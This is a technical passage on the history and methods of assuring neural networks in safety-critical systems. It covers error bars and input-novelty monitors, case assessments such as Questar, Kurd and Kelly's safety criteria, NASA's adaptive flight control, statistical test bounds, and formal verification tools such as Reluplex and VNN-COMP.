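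A model much simpler than a network shows why the error bars widen where training data are sparse. It divides the range of a single input into cells and predicts, for each cell, the average of the *n* training targets that fell there. The formula becomes *s*² = σ²(1 + 1/*n*). If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the error bars are ±6.0 °C in a cell with 100 examples and ±8.5 °C in a cell with one. Paven reports that researchers had proved a similar relation for radial basis function networks and observed it in experiments with perceptrons.

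However, the formula can be misleading for a radial basis function network with fixed centres, where *g*(*x*) consists of the hidden units' responses and a constant for the bias. The responses vanish far from every centre, so the second term can shrink there instead of growing, and the error bars may be narrow where there are no data. Paven points out that a weak response from all the hidden units can serve as a warning. He found no practical method of calculating error bars for classification.

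### Monitoring for novel inputs

Nabney and colleagues also recommended that every safety-critical application should monitor how novel its inputs are. They regarded the network as interpolating where the training data are dense and extrapolating, with unreliable results, where they are sparse. Developers therefore need an estimate of the density of the data. Fischer describes a mixture model,

*p*(*x*) = *P*(1)*p*₁(*x*) + … + *P*(*M*)*p*ₘ(*x*),

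with *m* = *M* in the last term. Each *p*ⱼ is a Gaussian with its own centre and width, and the proportions *P*(*j*) add up to 1. Developers choose all these values to minimise −Σ ln *p*(*x*ₙ) over the training inputs *x*ₙ, which makes those inputs as probable as possible under the model. In operation, the system calculates *p*(*x*) for each new input and gives a warning when the result is below a threshold. If the warning triggers a safe response, this is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs in operation and forces a safe response when a limit is crossed.

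Checking an input's estimated density works better than checking only its range. Suppose half the motor's training readings cluster around 60 °C and half around 120 °C, each with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A reading of 90 °C is well inside the range, but the estimated density is more than four million times as high at 130 °C as at 90 °C. The monitor would query a reading of 90 °C and might well accept one of 130 °C.

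The density is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Ten inputs, each divided into ten intervals, give ten billion cells, and Paven said that developers generally had fewer than 10,000 examples. A mixture model can work with fewer examples than cells, but Paven did not know whether anyone could quantify confidence in its estimate. The developers also have to choose the threshold by trial.

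Paven proposed estimating the overall failure rate from the error bars and the density estimate. He counts a failure as undetected when the error bars lie entirely in the safe region but the true value does not. The failure rate is the probability of this at each input, averaged over the inputs that the system will meet. For example, a network might predict the motor's winding temperature with a standard deviation of 3 °C, where the limit is 155 °C. If it predicts 148 °C, the upper bar is at 154 °C and there is no warning, but the true value has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. If 2 per cent of inputs produce this prediction and the others are far from the limit, the failure rate is about two in 10,000. The calculation needs no measured temperatures, which Paven counts as an advantage because the assessor can generate as many inputs as necessary. But this also means that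 the result is not checked against measurements, so it is only as accurate as the error bars and the density estimate.

### Questar

Clinicians were already using Questar, the first of the two applications. Oxford University had developed it with Oxford Instruments to help find sleep disorders from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Questar analysed a night's recording in ten seconds and in steps of one second, whereas analysis by hand took about an hour and used steps of 30 seconds. It distinguished wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement sleep and the deepest sleep, and converted the result into a wakefulness score between −1 and 1. Paven argued that Questar was safety-critical, even if it did not look it, because people with sleep disorders are often drowsy during the day and some of them drive.

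The assessors found that the developers had generally worked in a principled way. The developers had searched systematically for the best network size and kept script files so that they could repeat every experiment. They had tested the product under clinical conditions and compared its output with manual analyses on 7,200 samples. If each sample was one second long, the samples cover only two hours of sleep and are probably far from independent.

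The specification was less satisfactory. The developers wrote it early in the project but set performance targets only at the end, and the main developer told the assessors that the team had not used it much. Nor had the team asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be. Paven also found that the documentation did not explain why the developers had left the network's probabilities uncorrected, although their reason was acceptable. The probabilities were distorted because the training data contained equal numbers of examples from each class. For example, if the network gives a 60 per cent probability of wakefulness, but the patient is awake for only 10 per cent of the night and the other two classes share the rest equally, Bayes' theorem corrects the probability to 25 per cent.

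The product fell short on both of the project's technical proposals. The developers' error bars proved unreliable on new data. The network was known to tend to classify unfamiliar inputs as wakefulness, but nothing in the product monitored for such inputs. The assessors also doubted whether the data were representative, because nobody had studied the effect of different EEG recorders. According to Paven, all the data came from healthy young women. He listed this among the project's merits, as a sensible use of the knowledge that age, sex and health do not affect the relevant features of an EEG. That seems a bold assumption for a product meant for people with sleep disorders, although the clinical tests may have provided some evidence for it.

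The two accounts of the assessment differ on what kind of network Questar contained. Paven describes perceptrons and says the developers rejected radial basis functions as too slow, while Nabney and colleagues say the developers used radial basis functions. Perhaps they examined different versions, but under the York list, a standard should prevent this sort of ambiguity.

### The engine-management prototype

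Aston itself was developing the second application, with the manufacturer SAGEM. Engine-management systems use tables to look up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel. These tables typically divide each input, such as load or speed, into 16 bands. Engineers fill them in by laborious experiment and leave many cells empty, so the software interpolates linearly between the measured values. Aston wanted a network to interpolate more smoothly. At the time of the assessment, Aston had shown only that this was feasible for part of the problem.

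The assessors praised the thorough work on error bars, but the developers had not ranked their objectives. Performance, emissions, economy and driveability conflict, and their order of priority should determine what training tries to minimise. The developers' early findings were scattered across notebooks, and the assessors had difficulty tracing features of the design back to the specification.

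The developers had also trained the network on the sum of squared errors without testing the assumption behind it. If every target equals the correct value plus Gaussian noise of the same variance σ² everywhere, the negative logarithm of the probability of the data is

Σ(*y*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²/2σ² + constant,

with outputs *y*ₖ and targets *t*ₖ as in the alarm's performance function. Minimising the squared errors then finds the weights that make the data most probable. If the noise actually grows with engine speed, error bars based on a constant variance will be too narrow at high speed. The shape of the noise matters too, especially for rare events. Gaussian noise exceeds four standard deviations on one side in about three cases in 100,000. Laplace noise, which can have the same variance but has fatter tails, does so in about 175.

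Fischer later described ways to check the assumption, including a normal quantile plot, which compares the network's errors with those expected from Gaussian noise and gives a straight line if they match. He trained a perceptron on 100 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between 0.1 and 0.4. Its errors on inputs in that range followed the line, although a histogram of them hardly looked Gaussian. When he widened the range of test inputs to 0–0.7, the largest errors moved away from the line. An assessor could ask for such a plot from any regression project that has test data.

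### The claim of comparable effectiveness

Nabney and colleagues concluded that developers generally neglected documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions. Neither specification contained quantitative targets, and both teams had adopted a standard noise model without checking whether it suited their data. Nabney and colleagues attributed these problems partly to the iterative nature of the work, which makes it hard to fix a specification at the start, and partly to the lack of standards and the number of applications that academics had built. They suggested first deriving minimum performance from safety arguments, then making the specification more precise after the feasibility stage. They expected the problems to be temporary and noted that much conventional software is also poorly specified.

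They also concluded more broadly that, if developers work methodically and test properly, it should be possible to verify a network with "an effectiveness comparable to conventional software". A year earlier, Paven had used the stronger phrase "at least comparable".

Two cases were too few to establish this, and neither met the condition, because neither team had specified the performance it needed. One project also had no finished product to verify. The assessors did not examine a conventional program for comparison, and nobody knows how many faults they missed. A fair test would give assessors several networks and several conventional programs, all with known faults, and count how many they found in each. Aston had written the guidelines, built the prototype and helped to assess it, so only the Lloyd's Register assessors were independent in that case. The lead engineers of both projects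 found the procedure convincing, but they were poorly placed to know what it had missed.

The trial does support the more modest claim that assessors who understand networks well can find real weaknesses in a project, since these assessors found some. Nabney and colleagues acknowledged that few useful tests of data quality existed and that parts of the guidelines relied on rules of thumb, which they considered undesirable at the highest integrity levels. They had not yet investigated how the requirements should vary with the integrity level. Fischer's thesis mentions plans for at least one more case study but, for scheduling reasons, does not include any further ones.

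## Safety criteria, advisory roles and adaptive flight control, 1999–2007

No standard for neural networks appeared in the decade after the York list and the Aston trial. Companies mostly kept networks in roles where a person made the final decision, researchers at York tried to define safe behaviour for a network, and NASA put networks into the flight controls of a fighter aircraft.

### Networks that only advise

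In 2001 Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Kurd and Kelly, who cite this review as an extensive survey, name medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas of use. They thought industry had restricted these networks to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. D'Souza (2006), for example, used networks in a prototype advisory system for operators and discussed their disputed use in the nuclear industry.

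The motor alarm in the earlier example is also advisory, since the operator decides whether to shut the motor down. This limits the harm from a false alarm, because the operator can look at the gauges first. It protects much less against a missed alarm, because the operator then has no advice to check.

Rodvold proposed a development process for neural networks in critical applications in 1999. Kurd and Kelly objected that lifecycles of this kind lacked analytical steps such as hazard analysis and mostly treated the network as a black box, judged only by its outputs. They had the same objection to the Aston project's error bars and to ensembles, which combine several networks trained in different ways. Ensembles did better on test data, but an assessor still could not tell what function each member had learned.

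### Four safety criteria

Kurd and Kelly wanted criteria that described a network's behaviour and would apply to most types of network. They presented these criteria in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram for safety cases that York researchers used again in AMLAS, their later guidance for machine learning. The top claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. The strategy below it is to argue from four narrower claims, G2 to G5. Notes on the diagram define the terms and require a reason for using a network instead of conventional software. A diamond under each of the four claims means that the claim still needs its own argument and evidence.

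**G2** requires the network to have learned the right function. It guards against dangerous responses to ordinary inputs caused by wrong weights or an unsuitable structure. The York researchers later extended it to cover outputs that jump suddenly during a series of inputs. The network may cover only part of the desired function if its developers have dealt with all the hazards in that part. Kurd and Kelly did not think observing outputs would be enough to establish G2, and preferred methods that analyse individual units and weights. The sign check on the motor alarm's six products is a small example of such a method.

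**G3: the network's behaviour is predictable and repeatable.** A network may fail to meet this criterion if it forgets something as it learns. If the motor alarm kept learning in service and encountered only overloads for a year, it might stop responding to blocked coolant. A network that adds units as it learns can also run out of memory or start to produce its output too late. Developers could argue that a network meets G3 by showing that its learning stays within constraints derived from hazard analysis.

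**G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs.** It must detect and suppress a faulty input or remain in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly made this criterion optional, depending on the application. They defined a fault as an input outside the specified set, which is rather narrow because a stuck coolant sensor can give readings inside that set.

**G5** is the claim that the network does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the input. Developers can support it without looking inside the network, for instance by monitoring the output or putting a fixed bound on it. A bound suits a steering command, because a large steering angle is dangerous at high speed whatever the reason for it. A bound doesn't help with the motor alarm, because its wrong outputs lie in the same range as its correct ones.

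### The objection to process rules

Kurd and Kelly based their criteria on product arguments, which use evidence about the finished network. A process argument relies instead on the developers having carried out certain activities. The developers of the motor alarm could employ qualified staff, prove that the code computes the formula correctly and document every training run, and the network could still miss every case of blocked coolant.

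By 2007 Kurd and Kelly were working with Austin. The three criticised an earlier set of certification requirements, which they said covered matters such as team management and formal methods without explaining how these made the network's behaviour safer. Their description fits the York list of 1996, which Austin had helped to write, although that list also requires hazard analysis and tests of the trained network.

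The objection seems right about process rules alone, but product evidence also depends on process, because only the developers' records can show that they kept the test data out of training. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that process and product arguments might be closely linked for neural networks, and the later work accepted process arguments that clearly addressed a specific safety concern.

### Readable rules and limited learning

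To meet G2 and G3, an assessor needs some way to read what a network has learned. Kurd and Kelly therefore turned to "hybrid" networks, whose structure represents if-then rules. They described a safety lifecycle for them in 2003 and developed it further with Austin. They designed it for decision problems, though they thought it could apply more widely. It has six main steps:

1. Experts write down what they know as rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, and the team identifies hazards in terms of the real equipment.
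2. The team analyses how each rule could lead to a hazard, and may add rules to prevent this.
3. An algorithm translates the rules into a network.
4. In "dynamic" learning, training changes the weights and may add units that represent new rules. Between rounds of training, the team extracts the rules, checks them, and corrects them or chooses further training data.
5. The team analyses how far each rule may safely change in future and builds these limits into the network.
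6. In "static" learning, which can continue in service, the network adjusts its rules within the limits but cannot add units.

A single unit shows how such limits could work. It can represent the rule "sound the alarm if the winding is hot and the coolant flow is low". Each condition has the value 1 if true and 0 if false, and the unit sounds the alarm when its sum is positive. With two weights of 4 and a bias of −6, the sum is 2 if both conditions are true, −2 if only one is, and −6 if neither is.

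Suppose the developers allow learning to move each weight between 3.5 and 4.5 and the bias between −6.5 and −5.5. If both conditions are true, the smallest possible sum is 3.5 + 3.5 − 6.5 = 0.5. If only one is true, the largest possible sum is 4.5 − 5.5 = −1. If neither is true, the sum equals the bias, which is always negative. The unit will therefore follow the rule whatever it learns within these limits, and an assessor can check this before the motor enters service.

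Learning still has some use if the conditions can be partly true. If the winding is "0.8 hot" and the flow "0.8 low", the sum can be anywhere from −0.9 to 1.7, so the unit can learn from experience whether to sound the alarm in such borderline cases. But if a hot winding alone turned out to warrant the alarm, the unit could not learn that, because the sum for one condition always stays below zero. Someone would have to change the rule and repeat the hazard analysis.

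Kurd and Kelly had recognised this trade-off in 2003. The simplest safeguard is to allow learning only during development, but they warned that constraints could reduce the performance that made a network worth using. The later claim that hybrid networks preserve learning "without compromising on safety" seems too optimistic, at least for knowledge outside the limits. The method also works best when experts can state useful rules at the start, but people often choose a network because experts cannot do so. The York researchers described the resulting safety arguments as potential ones and reported no independent assessment of a working product.

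### What IEC 61508 contained

The text of IEC 61508 is narrower than some later accounts of it suggest. These report that the standard allowed neural networks only at SIL 1, the lowest level, and that a network could serve as a "safety bag". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* similarly says the standard recommends against any use of AI above SIL 1.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of the software part, IEC (1997), lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. The technique has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and is graded NR, "positively not recommended", at SIL 2 to 4. A developer can still use an NR technique, but must explain the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

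The published overview of techniques, IEC (2000), explains this entry. An AI-based system might predict faults, correct them, or support maintenance and supervision, using rules that developers could derive from the specification and check against it. The description does not mention neural networks, and the works it cites concern expert systems and automatic programming. A note refers to the negative recommendations under the same item of the table, so the published standard evidently kept the entry from the draft. The entry would not obviously apply to a network that performs the main function of a system, such as the motor alarm.

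The safety bag is a separate technique, which the 1997 draft recommends at SIL 2 to 4. It is a runtime monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. It checks only whether the main computer's actions are safe, which may be much easier than checking whether they are correct. Its own hardware and software should meet the appropriate integrity level. The natural way to use the technique with a neural network is to have a conventional safety bag monitor the network. Using a network as the safety bag would put the component that is hardest to verify where the evidence has to be strongest. The confusion may have arisen because the only work the overview cites for safety bags is a paper on using AI to improve software safety.

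Another part of the draft is harder to apply to neural networks because it requires developers to verify that a system's application data are complete and the values correct. If a network's weights count as application data, developers cannot do this for individual weights.

### Learning in flight

Aviation offered a stronger reason to let a network learn in service. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, argued that aircraft needed adaptive control to keep their handling qualities after damage. NASA tried adaptive control on a modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. According to a NASA fact sheet, the partners included Boeing, West Virginia University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, and one objective was to develop ways of verifying networks for flight-critical use.

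In an early version that Tech Briefs described, the network estimated stability and control derivatives, which are numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its own motion and to its control surfaces. A conventional algorithm then used these estimates to calculate the controller's settings, so the network did not command the control surfaces directly. The aviation site Skytrailer reports that preliminary flights used a network already trained on the aircraft's aerodynamic data. As long as such a network stays fixed, it flies with the same weights that engineers tested on the ground.

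The ultimate goal was a "direct adaptive" system, in which networks adjust the commands during flight in response to control errors. A controller with one learned number, *w*, shows why this is harder to verify. Suppose a pilot requests a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, the controller sends a command of 10*w*, and the aircraft rolls at *b* times the command. For an undamaged aircraft *b* is 1, so *w* = 1 gives the right rate. After each step, the controller adds a tenth of the remaining error to *w*.

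If damage halves *b*, the aircraft rolls at only 5 degrees per second, and a fixed controller would leave it there. The adaptive controller raises *w* to 1.5, which brings the rate to 7.5, and further adjustments bring it to 8.75 and then closer to 10.

The same learning rule is dangerous when a sensor fails. If the roll-rate sensor on an undamaged aircraft sticks at zero, the controller calculates an error of 10 at every step and adds 1 to *w* each time. After three steps, the aircraft is rolling at four times the requested rate. The rule can also be unstable without any fault. When the pilot requests 30 degrees per second, an error of 1 in an undamaged aircraft becomes −2 at the next step, then 4, then −8. An engineer who tested the controller only at 10 degrees per second would not discover this.

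Limiting *w* to 1.5 reduces the danger, because the stuck sensor can then make the aircraft roll at most one and a half times as fast as requested. But the limit also prevents the damaged aircraft from rolling faster than 7.5 degrees per second. NASA's engineers developed safety limiters to reduce the effect of wrong commands from the network and designed failure detection for the system.

Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* distinguishes a conventional mode from an enhanced mode that contained the research software. Boeing wrote the flight control software for both modes, and the Institute for Scientific Research wrote the adaptive network software. This separation of modes presumably let the pilot fall back on conventional control.

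NASA called these networks "non-deterministic", which is slightly misleading, because the controller above always learns the same value from the same sequence of errors. Engineers cannot know before the flight which sequence the controller will meet, so they have to show that the learning rule is safe for every plausible one. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on verifying the F-15 system, considered adaptive networks safe to use only if proper verification and validation were possible. Two NASA centres had produced a report on the subject in 2002, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* by Mackall, Nelson and Schumman. In 2006 Jacklin still presented the available methods as partial solutions. Taylor, who had contributed expertise to the NASA report, also wrote guidance with Pullum and Darrah on verifying neural networks.

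The project flew its networks. SpaceNews reported that a series of evaluation flights was complete, but said the software would have the full ability to compensate for damage "in its final form". *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, an April 2009 talk (Burken and Larson, 2009), listed two goals for the second generation: to fly a direct adaptive network and to show that it could adapt to simulated failures. The talk also presented flight results.

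Their safeguards included limits on structural loads and acceleration, and the pilot kept sudden sideways accelerations within half a g. An experiment with such limits and a test pilot on board needs much less evidence than certification for regular service, where the system would have to work in whatever conditions it met.

### Why no standard appeared

No standards body seems to have published its reasons for not issuing a neural network standard in these years, but researchers described obstacles that may explain why none was issued. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly found a "complete absence" of analytical methods for certifying networks. Keeping networks in advisory roles may also have reduced demand for a standard, although there is no direct evidence of this.

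Neural networks still lacked established methods well after 2007. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, screened 885 publications and analysed the 43 that met their criteria. They found ten recurring challenges and 54 methods to address them, but no generally agreed set of good engineering practices. They compared the situation to that of ordinary software several decades earlier. Standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, require developers to use proven methods, and hardly any existed for neural networks.

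## What testing, statistics and proof can show about a trained network

Two of the York demands of 1996 were much harder to meet than the rest. Entry 12 called for generalisation tests, and entry 13 for an investigation of the network's behaviour over the whole input space. Statistics can measure how far a set of tests supports a claim about other inputs. Since 2017, automated proof has also made it possible to check some properties for every input in a region.

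### Counting the inputs

Whether a team can test every combination of inputs depends on how many inputs the network has and how many values the team tests for each. Five inputs with 16 values each give 16^5 = 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer testing a million per second would finish in about a second. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for pictures of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs. With 256 grey levels, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1,888. A trillion computers, each testing a trillion images per second for a trillion years, would test about 10^43 of them.

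Most of these images are noise that no camera would produce. A team that cannot test them all can therefore sample the kinds of input the network will receive in operation, and use statistics to work out what conclusions the sample supports.

### A run of tests without failure

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this probability is 5 per cent or less, a network that bad would seldom get through. A team that sees *n* passes can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below *p*. The number of tests it needs follows from

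(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − *p*)) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 20 is 2.996 and −ln(1 − *p*) is very close to *p* when *p* is small.

A run of 3,000 tests without failure supports a failure probability below one in a thousand, and a run of three billion supports a probability below one in a billion. The upper limit for SIL 4, one failure in 10,000 demands, requires 30,000 successful demands. Aviation's target of 10^−9 per hour requires three billion hours of flight without failure, or about 342,000 years. If the team with the motor alarm holds back ten overheating events and the alarm sounds in time for all ten, the team can claim only that the alarm misses fewer than about 26 per cent of such events.

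The rule assumes that the tests are independent, which consecutive sensor readings are not, and that they come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. If a pedestrian detector fails half the time in fog, and fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, its overall failure rate is at least one in 200, but a million tests in clear weather would not reveal this. The correct answer to every test must also be known.

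Finally, the developers must freeze the network before the test and must not keep testing new ones until one passes. Suppose they train 20 networks that each fail on one input in a thousand, and test each on 3,000 fresh inputs. Each network has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. If they report only that one, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

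### Bounds from a test set and from the size of the network

Most networks fail some of their tests. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, covers this case. If a network fails a fraction *f* of *n* independent tests and its true failure rate is *p*, then for any margin *t*

P(*p* ≥ *f* + *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *t* = √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin *t* is about 1.2 percentage points. If the network gets 200 of them wrong, its true failure rate is below about 3.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

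Hoeffding's inequality applies the same margin to every failure rate, so the margin has to be wide enough for the least favourable rate, which is near a half. If the network passes all 10,000 tests, the inequality supports only a failure rate below 1.2 per cent, while the no-failure rule supports one below 0.03 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

Developers with few data would prefer a bound that they can compute from the training error and the size of the network, so that they need not hold anything back. The simplest bound of this kind extends Hoeffding's inequality. The calculation above assumes that the developers chose the network without seeing the test data, but training chooses a network precisely because it does well on the training data. The bound must therefore hold at once for every network that training could have chosen. If there are *K* of these, the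 probability that the data are misleading about at least one of them is at most *K* times as large, and the margin grows to

*t* = √((ln *K* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

A network with *W* weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of *K* = 2^(32*W*) possible networks, so ln *K* is about 22*W*. For the motor alarm's 37 weights and biases and 10,000 independent examples, the margin is 20 percentage points. For a network with 13,000 weights and the same number of examples, the margin is 380 percentage points, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take 1.4 billion examples.

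The bound is so loose because it covers networks that only memorise their examples, whether or not training tends to produce them. More refined bounds count the possible networks differently, but the problem persists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Europe's aviation regulator acknowledges that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. A held-out test set avoids the problem because *K* is then 1.

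All these bounds concern an average over inputs. A collision-avoidance system that performs excellently on average could still turn an aircraft towards another in a narrow set of encounters.

### Proving properties of ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a computer could rule out such failures in a realistic case, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the best advisory for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, a size that was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB, to reproduce the table.

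Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has 300 rectified linear units in six hidden layers and gives each advisory a score, where the lowest is best. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had ended in failure, the no-failure rule would support only the claim that the probability of failure is below two in a million.

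To prove a property, an engineer states it as a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The solver then searches that region for an input that breaks the condition. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

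The rectified linear units make the search hard because each can be either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can answer the question. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, about 2 × 10^90.

Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by letting units be temporarily inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input *x*, two hidden units that receive *x* and −*x*, and an output *y* equal to the sum of the units' outputs. Can *y* lie between 0.5 and 1 when *x* lies between 0 and 1? The solver starts with every value at 0 and proceeds as follows:

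1. It raises *y* to 0.5, the smallest value allowed.
2. Since *y* must equal the sum of the two units' outputs, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit now outputs 0.5 although the sum entering it is 0, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5.
4. The sum equals *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

Every equation now holds, and the solver has an answer, *x* = 0.5, without having guessed the state of either unit.

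Bounds on the values help to show that a network cannot produce a given output. Suppose the question is whether *y* can reach 2 for the same range of *x*. Since *x* is never negative, the second unit always outputs 0 and the first passes *x* on, so *y* cannot exceed 1. In larger networks, bounds do not always determine the state of every unit. Reluplex therefore tries both states of a unit after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu experiments, trying both states for about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

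Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them on some of the networks only:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
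| With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| The same, with a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away | 42 | Proved for all |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
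| Four properties that each require a particular advisory in one region | 1 each | Proved for all |

The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. The first property alone took about four and a half days of computing. On a set of eight simpler questions, Reluplex answered each in a minute and a half or less, while the best general-purpose solver answered only three within four hours each.

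The counterexample to the "weak left" property revealed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the property itself was wrong. The York researchers had expected conformance to be relatively easy to prove given a rigid specification. The ACAS Xu results suggest that proof is possible for a small network but takes a lot of computation, and that engineers can get even a short and exact property wrong.

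Checking ten properties also leaves most of the system's behaviour unexamined, and none of them implies that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

### Why proof is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers have failed for decades to solve quickly.

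The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not *c*" is 1 − *c*. For a clause with terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, one rectified linear unit is enough to calculate

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃).

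The value of *y* is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if one or more of them are 1. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, and the property to check is whether the total can equal *n*. A method that could answer this quickly for every network could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The inputs must also be 0 or 1, although a network accepts any number in between. The published proof adds a check for this, but an input of 0.5 passes the check as printed. The gap is easy to close with two more units that calculate max(0, ½ − *x*) + max(0, *x* − ½). For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum equals ½ only when *x* is 0 or 1, so requiring that value for every input completes the proof.

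NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a solver may still handle a particular network quickly. The result does not show which networks will be difficult.

### What verifiers handle now

Cheng and colleagues found in 2017 that a network's size was an imperfect guide to how long it would take to verify. They used a different encoding, mixed integer linear constraints, to find the largest leftward velocity that networks with 84 inputs, built to predict motion on a highway, could suggest when another vehicle was on the left. This took 5.4 seconds for a network with four layers of 10 units and 3.7 hours for one with four layers of 50, but nine minutes for four layers of 20 and only 28 seconds for four layers of 25. With 60 units per layer, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it could prove in about three hours that the velocity never exceeded 3 metres per second. Engineers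 may therefore be able to prove that a network stays within a limit even when finding its exact maximum would take too long.

The networks all learned from the same data, but their largest velocities ranged from 0.47 to 2.11, and some did not meet the safety requirement. An assessor who had approved only the data and the training method could not have assumed that the resulting network was safe.

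Many current verifiers calculate with ranges of values. If *x* lies between −1 and 1 in the small network whose units receive *x* and −*x*, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges puts *y* between 0 and 2, although *y* can never exceed 1. If the verifier splits the range of *x* at zero, one unit is inactive in each half, and the calculation gives the correct limit of 1. These verifiers use tighter versions of these bounds, split ranges where needed, and run many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

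Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are still among the benchmarks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. But organisers include problems that tools may fail to solve, so the size of a benchmark does not indicate what the tools can do.

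The timeouts on one set of six image classifiers are more informative. Their developers had trained them to be robust and easier to verify. For each classifier, a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, was given 10,000 problems, each of which was to determine whether any small change to the pixels of one test image could make the classifier wrong. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it failed to finish 5 per cent of the 60,000, ranging from 1.3 per cent for one network to 14.3 per cent for another.

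On small colour photographs, one of these networks classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the test images, the tool also proved that the answer would stay correct if any or all of the pixel values moved up or down by up to two brightness levels (2/255 of the range). Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a single proof covers about 10^2,147 images, far too many to test individually. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images, and each proof applies only to images close to one chosen photograph.

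The competition does include questions about a whole input space, such as those for control networks with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Other questions are closer to what a certifier might ask. Collins Aerospace contributed networks with up to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor data. One type of requirement for these networks resembles the rule that a hotter winding must never lower the motor alarm's output, but it applies only around particular recorded inputs.

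Verifiers can have faults too. A tool in the competition gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, and some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report a proof where none is possible. Over two months, an AI coding system directed by two researchers did most of the work on the tool that came second in 2026. Rounding also remains a problem, because many verifiers treat the network as computing with exact real numbers when it runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that counterexamples very close to a limit may therefore be valid on one implementation and not on another. Before relying on a proof, an assessor would need evidence about the verifier and about the software that runs the network in service.

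### Sweeping a grid and storing the errors

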